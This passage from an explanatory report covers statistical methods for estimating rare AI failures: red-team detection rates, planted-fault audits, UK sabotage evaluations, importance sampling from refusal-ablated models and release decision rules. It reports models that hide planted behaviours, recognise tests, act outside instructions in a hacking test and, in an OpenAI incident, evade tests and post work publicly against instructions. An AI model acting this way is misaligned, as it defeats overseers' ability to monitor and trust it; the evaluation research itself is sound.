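| 1 time in 10,000 | 0.04 bits for the better hypothesis | 0.96 bits for the worse hypothesis |

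In the top row, a single failure in 520 prompts counts in the system's favour. A system that fails one time in 100 should fail about five times in that many prompts, and one that fails half as often should fail two or three times, so a single failure fits the lower failure rate better.

A benchmark with no failures and a single observed failure are equally strong evidence when the failure rate p is about 0.69/n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that is about one in 750. The clean benchmark is stronger evidence at higher rates and weaker at lower ones. Doubling the number of prompts halves the rate at which the two are equal.

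The exact crossing point depends on comparing a rate with half that rate. If the comparison were with a rate 100 times lower, a single failure would be much stronger evidence for the higher rate, and the crossing point for 520 prompts would rise to about one in 220. The comparison also applies only to how often failures happen. One reproduced recipe is still enough to show that a model can produce a usable weapon recipe.

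A developer can also use Kaur's formula to work out how large a benchmark must be. To shift the odds tenfold towards the better hypothesis, a clean benchmark needs 458 prompts if the worse rate is 1 percent, 4,602 if it is 0.1 percent and 46,049 if it is 0.01 percent. The shift a developer needs depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than a needless delay. With at most 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds of a failure rate below about one in 70,000. For failures that rare, a developer needs other evidence, such as extrapolation from near-failures or a search by a red team.

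### When a red team finds nothing

Frankl and colleagues suggested in 1998 that the best method for deciding when to stop testing may be the one most likely to find a failure, because testers can then be most confident when it finds none. Kaur adds that it also matters how often the method reports a failure in an acceptable system. The strength of a clean campaign depends on two probabilities, which are different from the failure rates of pockets in earlier sections:

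q1 = the chance that the campaign finds the fault in a faulty system  
q0 = the chance that it reports a failure in an acceptable system

Suppose an adversarial campaign has probability q1 of finding a failure in a faulty system and q0 of finding one in an acceptable system. If it finds no failures, the likelihood ratio for a faulty system over an acceptable one is (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). With q1 at 0.9 and q0 at 0.1, the ratio is 1/9, which would lower a 50 percent suspicion of a fault to 10 percent. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a system's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000.

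Suppose q1 is still 0.9 but q0 is 0.85. A faulty system then gets a clean result 10 percent of the time, and an acceptable system gets one 15 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 2/3, so a clean result provides about 0.58 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable and lowers a 50 percent suspicion that it is faulty only to 40 percent. Five clean campaigns of this kind provide 2.92 bits, less than one clean campaign of the better kind. If q1 and q0 were equal, a clean result would provide no evidence.

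Kaur chose these values for illustration, and they don't describe any real red team. But a high q0 is quite plausible for language models, since enough effort can probably make any of them produce something objectionable. A team that breaks nearly every model it tests will have an impressive attack success rate, yet its results are little help in identifying the dangerous ones. Even a reported failure raises the odds of a real fault by only 6 percent if the team has a 0.9 probability of reporting a failure when a model has a real fault and a 0.85 probability when it doesn't.

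Testers can lower q0 by counting only the failure that matters, such as weapon instructions that an expert confirms would work, and ignoring rude or vaguely worrying answers. A stricter standard may also lower q1, so they need to measure both.

### A hundred probes, one trial

A red-teamer who sends a model 100 prompts and finds no failures cannot use the rule of three to report a failure rate below 3 percent. Kaur calls applying the rule to such prompts the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the analysis in their own favour. The rule requires independent draws, but the red-teamer writes each prompt in light of the earlier answers. If the red-teamer speaks only English and the weakness appears only in Spanish, all 100 prompts will miss it for the same reason.

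Each whole campaign counts as one trial. To repeat it independently, testers must start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the previous attempt. Counting campaigns gives much weaker limits under the rule. After one campaign with no failures, the exact formula allows a success rate of up to 95 percent for campaigns of that kind, and after five it still allows 45 percent. These limits apply to how often such a campaign would break the model, not to how often ordinary users would meet a failure.

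Few developers can afford dozens of expert campaigns, so they have to rely on each one being good. Repeating a campaign also helps less than the formula implies if the teams share blind spots. Suppose a campaign finds 90 percent of possible faults, and no campaign of its kind could find the other 10 percent. A second campaign that found no faults would then give no further reassurance, although the formula would add another 3.17 bits for it.

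### Models with a known fault

To estimate q1, testers must run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the fault, and count how often they find the fault. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate, and that nobody can judge how much a clean result proves without it. *SteerCheck* (2026), which covers audits that alter a model's internal activity, likewise calls a negative audit "uninterpretable" until a positive control shows that a model can pass its statistical test.

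In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 positive controls from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, and then trained the model not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and listed ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

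With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best added tool, which had a second AI write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 percent.

If an audit found faults 22.2 percent of the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower a 50 percent suspicion that a model is faulty only to 44 percent. If it found faults 58 percent of the time, the suspicion would fall to 30 percent. Both figures are best cases, because false alarms would make a clean result weaker evidence. *AuditBench* doesn't measure how often the agent would clear a model without a planted behaviour, because all 56 models had one and the agent had to make ten guesses about each.

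The detection rate also varied greatly between faults. Using chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. A laboratory that measured q1 with the first fault would badly overestimate its chance of finding the second. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model.

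A model with a planted fault works as a positive control only if it shows that fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria fixed in advance. Each had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B without the planted behaviour. Seven passed. If testers miss a fault that a model hardly ever shows, the problem may be the control rather than their method.

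Even a good control can mislead if the model under test recognises the test and behaves well, while the control does not. Kaur notes that the measured q1 is then too high for the model under test, so a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### A British search for sabotage

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a test that found no failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and received tasks that it could quietly do badly. Some tasks involved making a model less inclined to preserve itself, and in some of these that model was the assistant itself. Another AI, built on Anthropic's testing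 tool Petri, played the users and simulated the computer system.

An AI grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of these and judged them all false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable excuse for imperfect work. Souly and colleagues concluded that they had found no sabotage, which they called "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage in the early Opus 4.5.

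That wording seems about right. A model that sabotaged such tasks often and clumsily would probably have been caught, so the result is evidence against that possibility. It does not support a numerical limit on the rate of sabotage, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke misbehaviour rather than sampling them from real research work. There is also no measured value for q1. The researchers say that the grader was hard to adjust because they had no confirmed case of sabotage to adjust it with. A positive control would provide one. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could read Petri's transcripts found the planted behaviour in 30.9 percent of runs, but that figure can't be used for q1 because the transcripts came from Petri's standard scenarios and concerned other faults.

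Other findings also weaken the result. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused the safety research tasks, and a model that openly refuses a task gives little evidence about whether it would secretly sabotage it. With reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3 percent of cases, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent. The researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. They acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

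The institute later tested four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, and again found no unprompted sabotage. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues also added a test of whether a model will continue sabotage already under way. This could partly fill the gap, because any model that continues gives the grader real examples to detect. But it would not show how often the main test catches a model that starts sabotage on its own.

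In July 2026, the institute ran a different kind of test, in which seven models attacked simulated company networks. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that investigators found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 targeted real software developers. Mythos 5 is a later model and the task was hacking, so this doesn't contradict the clean results on research sabotage. But it would have been wrong to conclude from those results that Claude models generally stay within their instructions.

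## Can rare failures be measured by oversampling and correcting?

A red team can find a rare failure but can't measure how often users will meet it. Measuring that with a random sample takes more cases than most companies can afford to judge. Importance sampling, an old statistical method, combines the two approaches. Testers draw most of their cases from places where they expect failures, then reduce each failure's weight in proportion to how much they oversampled that kind of case. Where this works, testers don't have to choose entirely between random and adversarial testing.

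### Weighting each failure

As before, Q(t) is the probability that a user enters input t, and V(t) is the probability that a tester picks it. Let f(t) be 1 if the system fails on t and 0 if it passes. Multiplying and dividing by V(t) leaves the overall failure probability unchanged:

θ = Σ Q(t) · f(t) = Σ V(t) · [Q(t)/V(t)] · f(t)

The right-hand side is the average value of [Q(t)/V(t)] · f(t) when testers pick cases according to V. So if they draw n cases, they can estimate θ by

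(1/n) × Σ [Q(t)/V(t)] · f(t), summed over the n test cases.

If testers pick a test case 1,000 times as often as users would enter it, a failure on that case counts as a thousandth of a failure. The formula also works for a model whose answers to the same test case vary, if f(t) is the result of one sampled answer.

Suppose users reach a failure pocket once in 100,000 inputs, and every input in it fails. Testers run 1,000 tests and arrange for each one to have a 10 percent chance of landing in the pocket. They should see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. The estimate is 100 × 0.0001/1,000 = 0.00001, which is correct. The number of failures will vary from one test to another, with a relative standard error of

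√((1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1)) ≈ 9.5 percent.

A random sample would need about 11 million cases for the same precision.

The method works only if V(t) is above zero for every failing input that users might enter, because a failure that testers can never pick adds nothing to the estimate. Even then, the estimate can be far off if testers neglect a pocket of failures. Suppose the other 900 or so tests in the example come from ordinary use, and the system has a second, unsuspected pocket that adds 0.0001 to the failure rate. Those tests will miss it about 91 percent of the time. The estimate will then be about 0.00001 when the true figure is 0.00011, and the calculated error will still be only 9.5 percent. In the remaining cases, a single hit will usually push the estimate to about ten times the true figure. Over many repetitions the errors cancel, so statisticians call the estimate unbiased, but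 a company that runs the test once will probably get a number 11 times too low.

### What testers have to know beforehand

The first example was also unrealistically easy, because testers who knew the pocket's location, its share of use and that everything in it fails would not need to run a test. In a more realistic case, one in 100,000 of the general-purpose assistant's conversations is about weapons, and 1 percent of those produce usable weapon instructions. If half of 10,000 test cases come from these conversations, testers should see about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is then one in 10 million conversations, with a relative error of about 14 percent. To match that precision, random sampling would need about 500 million conversations, or 16 months of the assistant's traffic.

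Here the testers need to know only that weapons conversations are risky and how common they are. An automatic classifier could count them in old logs, which takes much less work than judging answers. Ten million logged conversations would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate their share to within about 20 percent. But any error in that share also distorts the estimated failure rate. If the classifier misses half the weapons conversations, the estimate may be half what it should be, and extra tests will not reveal the error.

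Unlike proportional allocation across classes, this design gives a rare class far more tests than its share of use, then uses weights to correct for the difference. Calculating those weights requires knowing how likely each test was to be chosen. A human red-teamer who writes prompts by intuition can't supply those probabilities. Testers therefore have to plan the correction before they start, because nobody can turn an ordinary red-team report into a failure rate afterwards.

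### Driverless cars in hostile traffic

The most impressive results come from driverless cars, where researchers can estimate Q from recordings of how people drive. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) found that adding a few hostile manoeuvres to otherwise natural traffic could greatly reduce the miles needed for a test without biasing the result. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to decide when to make such manoeuvres.

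The surrounding cars normally drive as people do. At selected moments, one of them may cut in or brake with a much higher probability than a human driver would. The weight of a test run is the product, over all its time steps, of

natural probability of the manoeuvre / probability in the test.

If a driver would cut in once in 10,000 such moments and the test makes it happen half the time, that step multiplies the weight of any resulting crash by the ratio of the two probabilities, 0.0002. Steps with natural driving multiply it by 1. It is important to keep the hostile steps few because a product of hundreds of unequal ratios would vary wildly from run to run.

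The hostile cars were hard to train because almost nothing dangerous happens in normal traffic, so in one experiment Feng and colleagues discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps and trained only on the critical ones. In a simulated two-lane highway test, the hostile traffic raised the crash rate from 0.16 to 3,210 per million runs, so each crash counted, on average, as about a twenty-thousandth of a crash when estimating the natural rate. Estimating that rate to within 30 percent took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million.

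The researchers could check this because ordinary simulation takes little computing power. They ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, and the weighted results matched those tests on the crash rate, the types of crash and the speed differences on impact, within the precision of the test. The same hostile traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program without further training. On two physical test tracks, a real car drove among virtual ones, and the estimates reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The researchers calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

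One way of training the hostile cars produced more and more crashes during training, but the weighted estimate was too low. A red team that judged itself by the number of crashes would have preferred this version. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes how to reduce the risk of underestimation by building the test distribution from several parts that together cover every kind of dangerous situation. Testers still need to know what those kinds are.

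Feng and colleagues varied only the other vehicles and the road layout, so a car that cannot see in heavy rain could pass all their tests, and the estimate would leave out its crashes in rain. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (2026), Qian, Xu and colleagues instead choose cases from a very large study of everyday driving, so that the cases represent normal conditions and also cover high-risk ones.

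### Sampling from an unsafe version of a language model

Nobody can calculate the probability that a user will send a chatbot a particular message, but the model assigns a probability to every answer it might write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's probabilities to estimate the elicitation probability of a single prompt.

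Researchers first make an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the difference that corresponds to refusing, and partly remove it. The unsafe version then answers a harmful prompt many times, and an AI judge marks the harmful answers. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the original is a thousand times less likely than the unsafe version to write an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

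The weights become erratic if the two versions differ too much. The researchers therefore use the unsafe version only for the start of an answer and the original for the rest, or blend the two versions' probabilities at each step. Blending also ensures that any answer the original could write remains possible, as importance sampling requires.

To show why single tests are not enough, Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five models trained to refuse them. They compared one answer per request, at temperature zero, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

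| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes may account for some of this increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests even if the model never misbehaved. The large differences between models suggest that false alarms aren't the whole explanation, but people would need to check the flagged answers to know how many are false alarms. In any estimate of a very rare failure, most of the reported failures may be mistakes once the failure rate falls below the judge's rate of false alarms.

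Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Overall, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. But they compared the estimate for each prompt with a reference set of 10,000 ordinary answers, which would contain only about one failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that the reference is unreliable for such rare failures, and they left out prompts whose reference set contained no failures. The method also gives some far smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one prompt on Phi-4, which would take too many ordinary answers to confirm.

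### An outside test with larger errors

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with its own on three harmful prompts, using the Llama 8B model. The paper's method uses only the original model. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it copies beginnings that seem likely to turn harmful, drops some of the others and adjusts the weights so that the total stays correct. The estimates below are averages of five runs with 1,024 samples each.

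| Prompt about | Rate in 10,000 ordinary answers | Estimate from unsafe version | Estimate from copied beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The estimates from the unsafe version were off by 31 to 129 percent. Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own method doing well and may not have tuned the rival method as well as its inventors would. But neither method looks clearly worthwhile for failures this common, because averaging five ordinary samples of 1,024 answers each would have given typical errors of about 9, 7 and 28 percent.

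A tiny model writes a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries. To measure this rarer failure, the best version of the new method needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. That saving is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gains in driving.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of a failure changes after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold for stories, which raised the true failure rate from 4 to 29 per 100,000. When they reused samples drawn to find the most toxic stories, the unsafe-version method underestimated the new rate by 58 percent because those samples contained too few mildly toxic stories. The errors with copied beginnings were between 1 and 14 percent, which gives that method a practical advantage because developers revise their definitions of harm fairly often.

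### The same request in other words

The probability that one prompt elicits a harmful answer, even when measured accurately, is a poor guide to the probability for other wordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model. Llama 3.1 8B had a 1.3 in 10 million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28 percent chance for the worst rewording. To estimate the failure rate in actual use, testers therefore have to account for the different ways people ask, which again requires the profile Q.

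Correcting for oversampled inputs is harder than correcting for oversampled answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied how often very small models produce a particular word when given random inputs from a known distribution. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. For the rarest words, importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the word and so gave an estimate of zero. The researchers knew both the target word and the exact input distribution, so the method will probably do worse on a vaguely defined harm in real conversations.

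Another method recombined pieces of the models' internal activity and avoided estimates of zero, but it tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that the best choice depended on whether overestimating or underestimating was worse. A developer checking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate, while one deciding where to send a small team of auditors may not.

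### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't require testers to know where the failures are. They measure the elicitation probabilities of a modest number of prompts and use the highest probabilities to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

For each prompt with elicitation probability p, the researchers calculate the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line for many kinds of data. The researchers fit a line to the points and extend it to rarer prompts.

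If the line is right, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p for the worst prompt by the same factor. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.0001 and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001, then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, or by a quarter. Each further tenfold increase should reduce it by a quarter again.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
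|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.2 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.9 | 0.02 |

Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 AI-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

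The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that will fail in use.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes little computing, but a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. In cases where no prompt in the small set had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but one in the large set did, the forecasts gave the correct warning 75 percent of the time. An estimate from an unsafe version of the model could reduce the computing needed for this kind of test.

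Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches. They used their estimates for 30 percent of the rewritten requests to predict the worst of the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups, which made prediction easier than it would be for new kinds of requests.

The extrapolation also assumes that the worst failures are more extreme versions of milder ones. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, prompts without the password would have low elicitation probabilities that give no evidence of the failure, and the extrapolation would miss it. Jones and colleagues note that their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas popular chatbots receive billions of messages.

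### What a fuzzer has yet to find

Software engineers face a similar problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. After a long run without a bug, they want to know the residual risk, the probability that the next input will reveal one. *STADS* (2018) treats this as a problem in ecology. A biologist who keeps catching species for the first time can infer that many more remain, and a fuzzer that keeps reaching new parts of the code probably has more to find.

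The usual calculation, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of observations. If each of 10,000 tests follows one path through a program and 20 of the paths have occurred only once, the chance that the next test follows a new path is about 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent. If all remaining bugs lie on paths that no test has followed, the chance that the next test triggers one is no higher than that. This limit doesn't cover bugs in code that earlier tests ran without triggering them. The rule of three would give a smaller upper limit, 0.03 percent, after 10,000 independent tests with no failures, so the Good–Turing estimate is more useful for deciding whether a search is still reaching anything new.

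Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that the estimate can be badly wrong when one test reaches many parts of the code at once. In their example, the hundredth test enters a long unexplored section, and the number of parts seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that reached at least one such part. There are three, which gives 3 percent. On eight real programs, the typical error of their method was a fifth of the old estimate's. An engineer using the old estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted about seven times as much testing time as one using the new method.

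Both calculations assume that the fuzzer draws its inputs from a fixed distribution. Many fuzzers instead keep the inputs that reached new code and modify them to reach more, much as a red-teamer builds on a prompt that nearly worked. The chance of finding a particular bug therefore rises during the search, so estimates based on earlier tests can understate the next test's chance of success. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this error adaptive bias and develop the first estimators to deal with it. The experiments in *STADS* suggest that the bias shrinks as discoveries become rarer. For adaptive fuzzers, Lee and Böhme reduced the error in estimates of the chance of reaching new code by up to a factor of ten compared with Good–Turing.

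When ecologists find a rare plant and search more thoroughly nearby, they can correct for this oversampling with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which gives each observation a weight of one divided by its chance of being in the sample. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends developing similar corrections for adaptive software tests. The method is close to importance sampling, and both require the analyst to know how likely the search was to include each case.

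Residual risk also concerns the next test, while a company usually cares about the next user. In the terms used for failure pockets, it is a detection rate, so an engineer who wants the failure rate must still correct for how the fuzzer's inputs differ from real users' inputs.

### Users and models that react

Changes in ordinary use are the easiest to handle. Testers who recorded how they chose each case can replace the old profile with a new one and recalculate the failure rate without running more tests. If the billing company expands abroad, for example, it can give foreign-currency refunds more weight. This works as long as the original test covered the newly common requests and customers make them in much the same way as before.

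Attackers are harder to account for. If someone publishes a prompt that causes the failure, an estimate of one failure in 10 million conversations could become too low by a factor of a thousand or more overnight. Jones and colleagues limit their forecasts to users who do not adapt their prompts to the model, and to future queries that resemble those in the test.

Importance sampling corrects for how often a prompt appears, but not for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. A model might easily recognise a set full of requests about weapons and sabotage, and the estimated failure rate would then be precise but too low. Testers can reduce this risk by oversampling dangerous conversations from real logs instead of writing new ones, so that each prompt looks natural even though the mixture does not. They would still depend on a judge that recognises every kind of harm, and Angell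 and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful answers that the judge misses.

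## Weighing the average pass rate against failure pockets before release

Even a company that knew exactly how often its system failed would still have to decide whether to release it. The assistant with three failure pockets handles 99.9 percent of its million daily conversations correctly, but about once every ten days it gives somebody usable instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each failure does, who suffers it, and what people would use instead if the company did not release the assistant.

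### What each pocket costs

Suppose a mild failure from pocket A, such as a botched unit conversion, does 1 unit of harm. A dangerous drug dose from pocket B does 1,000 units and a weapon recipe from pocket C does 1,000,000. Multiplying each cost by the number of failures a day gives the expected daily harm:

1,000 × 1 + 10 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,000

Pocket A accounts for 99 percent of the failures, so removing it would raise the pass rate from 99.9 to 99.999 percent, but it would cut expected harm by only 0.9 percent. Removing pocket C would cut expected harm by 90 percent and barely change the pass rate.

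Nobody can measure these harms well, and the ranking depends on them. If a weapon recipe did 100,000 units of harm, C would do no more harm than B. Suppose one unit is a dollar. The higher figure, $1 million per recipe, would be about right if one recipe in 10,000 led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, with each death valued at $10 million. If one recipe in 100 led to such an attack, the harm per recipe would be $100 million, and C would account for 99.9 percent of all the harm.

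Relying on the pass rate doesn't avoid this problem, because it implicitly treats all three costs as equal. A rough guess at the costs is almost certainly more accurate.

### Four decision rules

Suppose the developers have time to remove only one pocket. The table shows the effect on the pass rate and on three measures of harm. The worst days are the 5 percent with the most harm, and we assume that failures occur independently.

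| | No repair | Remove A | Remove B | Remove C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 99.899% | 99.999% | 99.900% | 99.899% |
| Expected daily harm | 111,000 | 110,000 | 101,000 | 11,000 |
| Average harm on the worst days | 1.11 million | 1.11 million | 1.10 million | 18,000 |
| Worst single failure | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

All three measures of harm favour removing C. The harder decision is whether to release the assistant if C is still there.

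A company that minimises expected harm would release the assistant if its benefits exceed 111,000 units a day, or 0.111 units per conversation. That is about a ninth of the harm from a botched unit conversion, and most conversations are probably worth more than that to the user. The company would therefore release the assistant with pocket C in it. The best argument for this rule is that it counts everyone's losses and gains, including small ones that add up over millions of people. Its main weakness is that the answer depends mostly on C's failure rate and the harm per failure, the numbers the company knows least about.

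Another rule is to cap the worst case by refusing to release any system that could cause a failure beyond a certain size, however useful it is. The case for a cap is strongest when the harm is irreversible and attackers can make it more frequent, because the company can apply the cap without knowing the failure rate. But with enough effort, people can probably get any general-purpose model to produce almost any output, so a strict cap would block all such models.

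A more practical cap limits the chance that a catastrophic failure happens at all. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. If the model gives one answer to each of n inputs, it is

1 − ∏(1 − e(tᵢ)), multiplied over all n inputs,

where e(tᵢ) is the elicitation probability of input tᵢ. For pocket C, the aggregate risk is about 10 percent in a day and 95 percent in 30 days. To keep it below 1 percent for a year, the developers would have to bring the failure rate below about one in 36 billion conversations. Demonstrating that with random tests would take more than 100 billion conversations without a failure, or about 300 years of the assistant's traffic. Any evidence that the assistant stays below such a cap would have to come from something else, such as tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

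Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is a compromise between these rules. It is the average loss in the worst X percent of outcomes, for a chosen X. On the worst 5 percent of days, the assistant causes an average of 1.11 million units of harm, ten times its overall average. This measure is useful when harm does more damage if it comes all at once. For example, a poisons unit that can treat ten patients a day may not cope with a thousand in one afternoon.

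The result depends on what the company counts as an outcome. If it looked at the worst 0.1 percent of conversations instead of the worst days, that group would contain nearly all the harm, and the rule would rank these repairs almost exactly by expected harm. A company also has the least data on the worst outcomes.

A company could also require a minimum standard for every affected group. This would catch the billing assistant's trouble with foreign-currency refunds, which barely showed in the average. Supporters of a minimum standard can argue that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another, especially when a failure harms people who don't use the product, such as those who could be killed by a weapon the assistant helped someone build.

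Under this rule, the company would need 299 cases without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the assistant fails on less than 1 percent of requests in a class. The 60 billing classes would need about 18,000 cases. Even an assistant that failed on only 0.3 percent of requests in every class would probably fail at least once in about 35 of the 60 classes. The company would have to allow some failures, which would require still more tests.

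A minimum standard also helps little if the company meets it by withdrawing the assistant from everyone. Customers with foreign-currency refunds benefit more if the company sends their requests to a human and keeps the assistant for everyone else.

### A hundred attackers a day

The calculation so far assumes that people reach pocket C by accident. Suppose that 100 attackers a day learn how to reach it and each gets one weapon recipe. Expected daily harm becomes

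1,000 + 10,000 + 100.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,111,000

This is about 900 times the original figure, although the pass rate has fallen only from 99.899 to 99.889 percent. An average conversation would now have to be worth about 100 units to justify the release, compared with 0.111 before. The company that minimises expected harm would therefore no longer release the assistant.

The new figure may be too high, because 100 copies of the same recipe probably don't do 100 times as much harm as one. Even if only one of the 100 recipes each day added any harm, though, the expected total would be about 1.1 million units, ten times the original. The harm assumed per recipe may also be too low, since someone who searched for a weapon recipe is far more likely to use it than someone who came across it by chance.

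Attackers matter much less for pocket A, because nobody gains anything from a botched unit conversion. So a company should ask, for each pocket, whether anyone would want to find it. If so, the failure rate among ordinary users is a poor measure of how much the pocket matters.

### Shared failures, staged release and the cost of waiting

An assistant that gets a drug dose wrong may repeat the error to everyone who asks, whereas a pharmacist who makes the same error endangers only that pharmacy's customers. Suppose an assistant gives an average of ten dangerous doses a day, and after an update it gives none for 99 days and then 1,000 on the hundredth. The average and the pass rate stay the same, but the average harm from wrong doses on the worst 1 percent of days rises from about 19,000 units to 1 million.

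The company can also repair every copy at once, which no profession can do with its members. The total harm from a pocket is therefore its daily harm times the number of days before the company stops it. Pocket B would do 3.65 million units of harm in a year, but only 30,000 if monitoring caught it and the company disabled those answers within three days. Monitoring helps less with pocket C, because the company can't take back a recipe that someone has already read. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't withdraw the model either.

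OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited access kept a mistake manageable. During internal use, a model for very long tasks misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole task as it unfolds and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the actions they missed were all minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

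Even so, OpenAI could not undo everything. The model had posted its work on a public contest page, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already copied the method. The damage was slight, but it would not have been if the post had contained something dangerous.

Staged release works best for failures that are common enough to show up early. If the company first gave the assistant to 1 percent of its users, those users would have about 10,000 conversations a day and would encounter pocket B about once every ten days and pocket C about once every 1,000 days. A three-month trial would probably reveal B and miss C.

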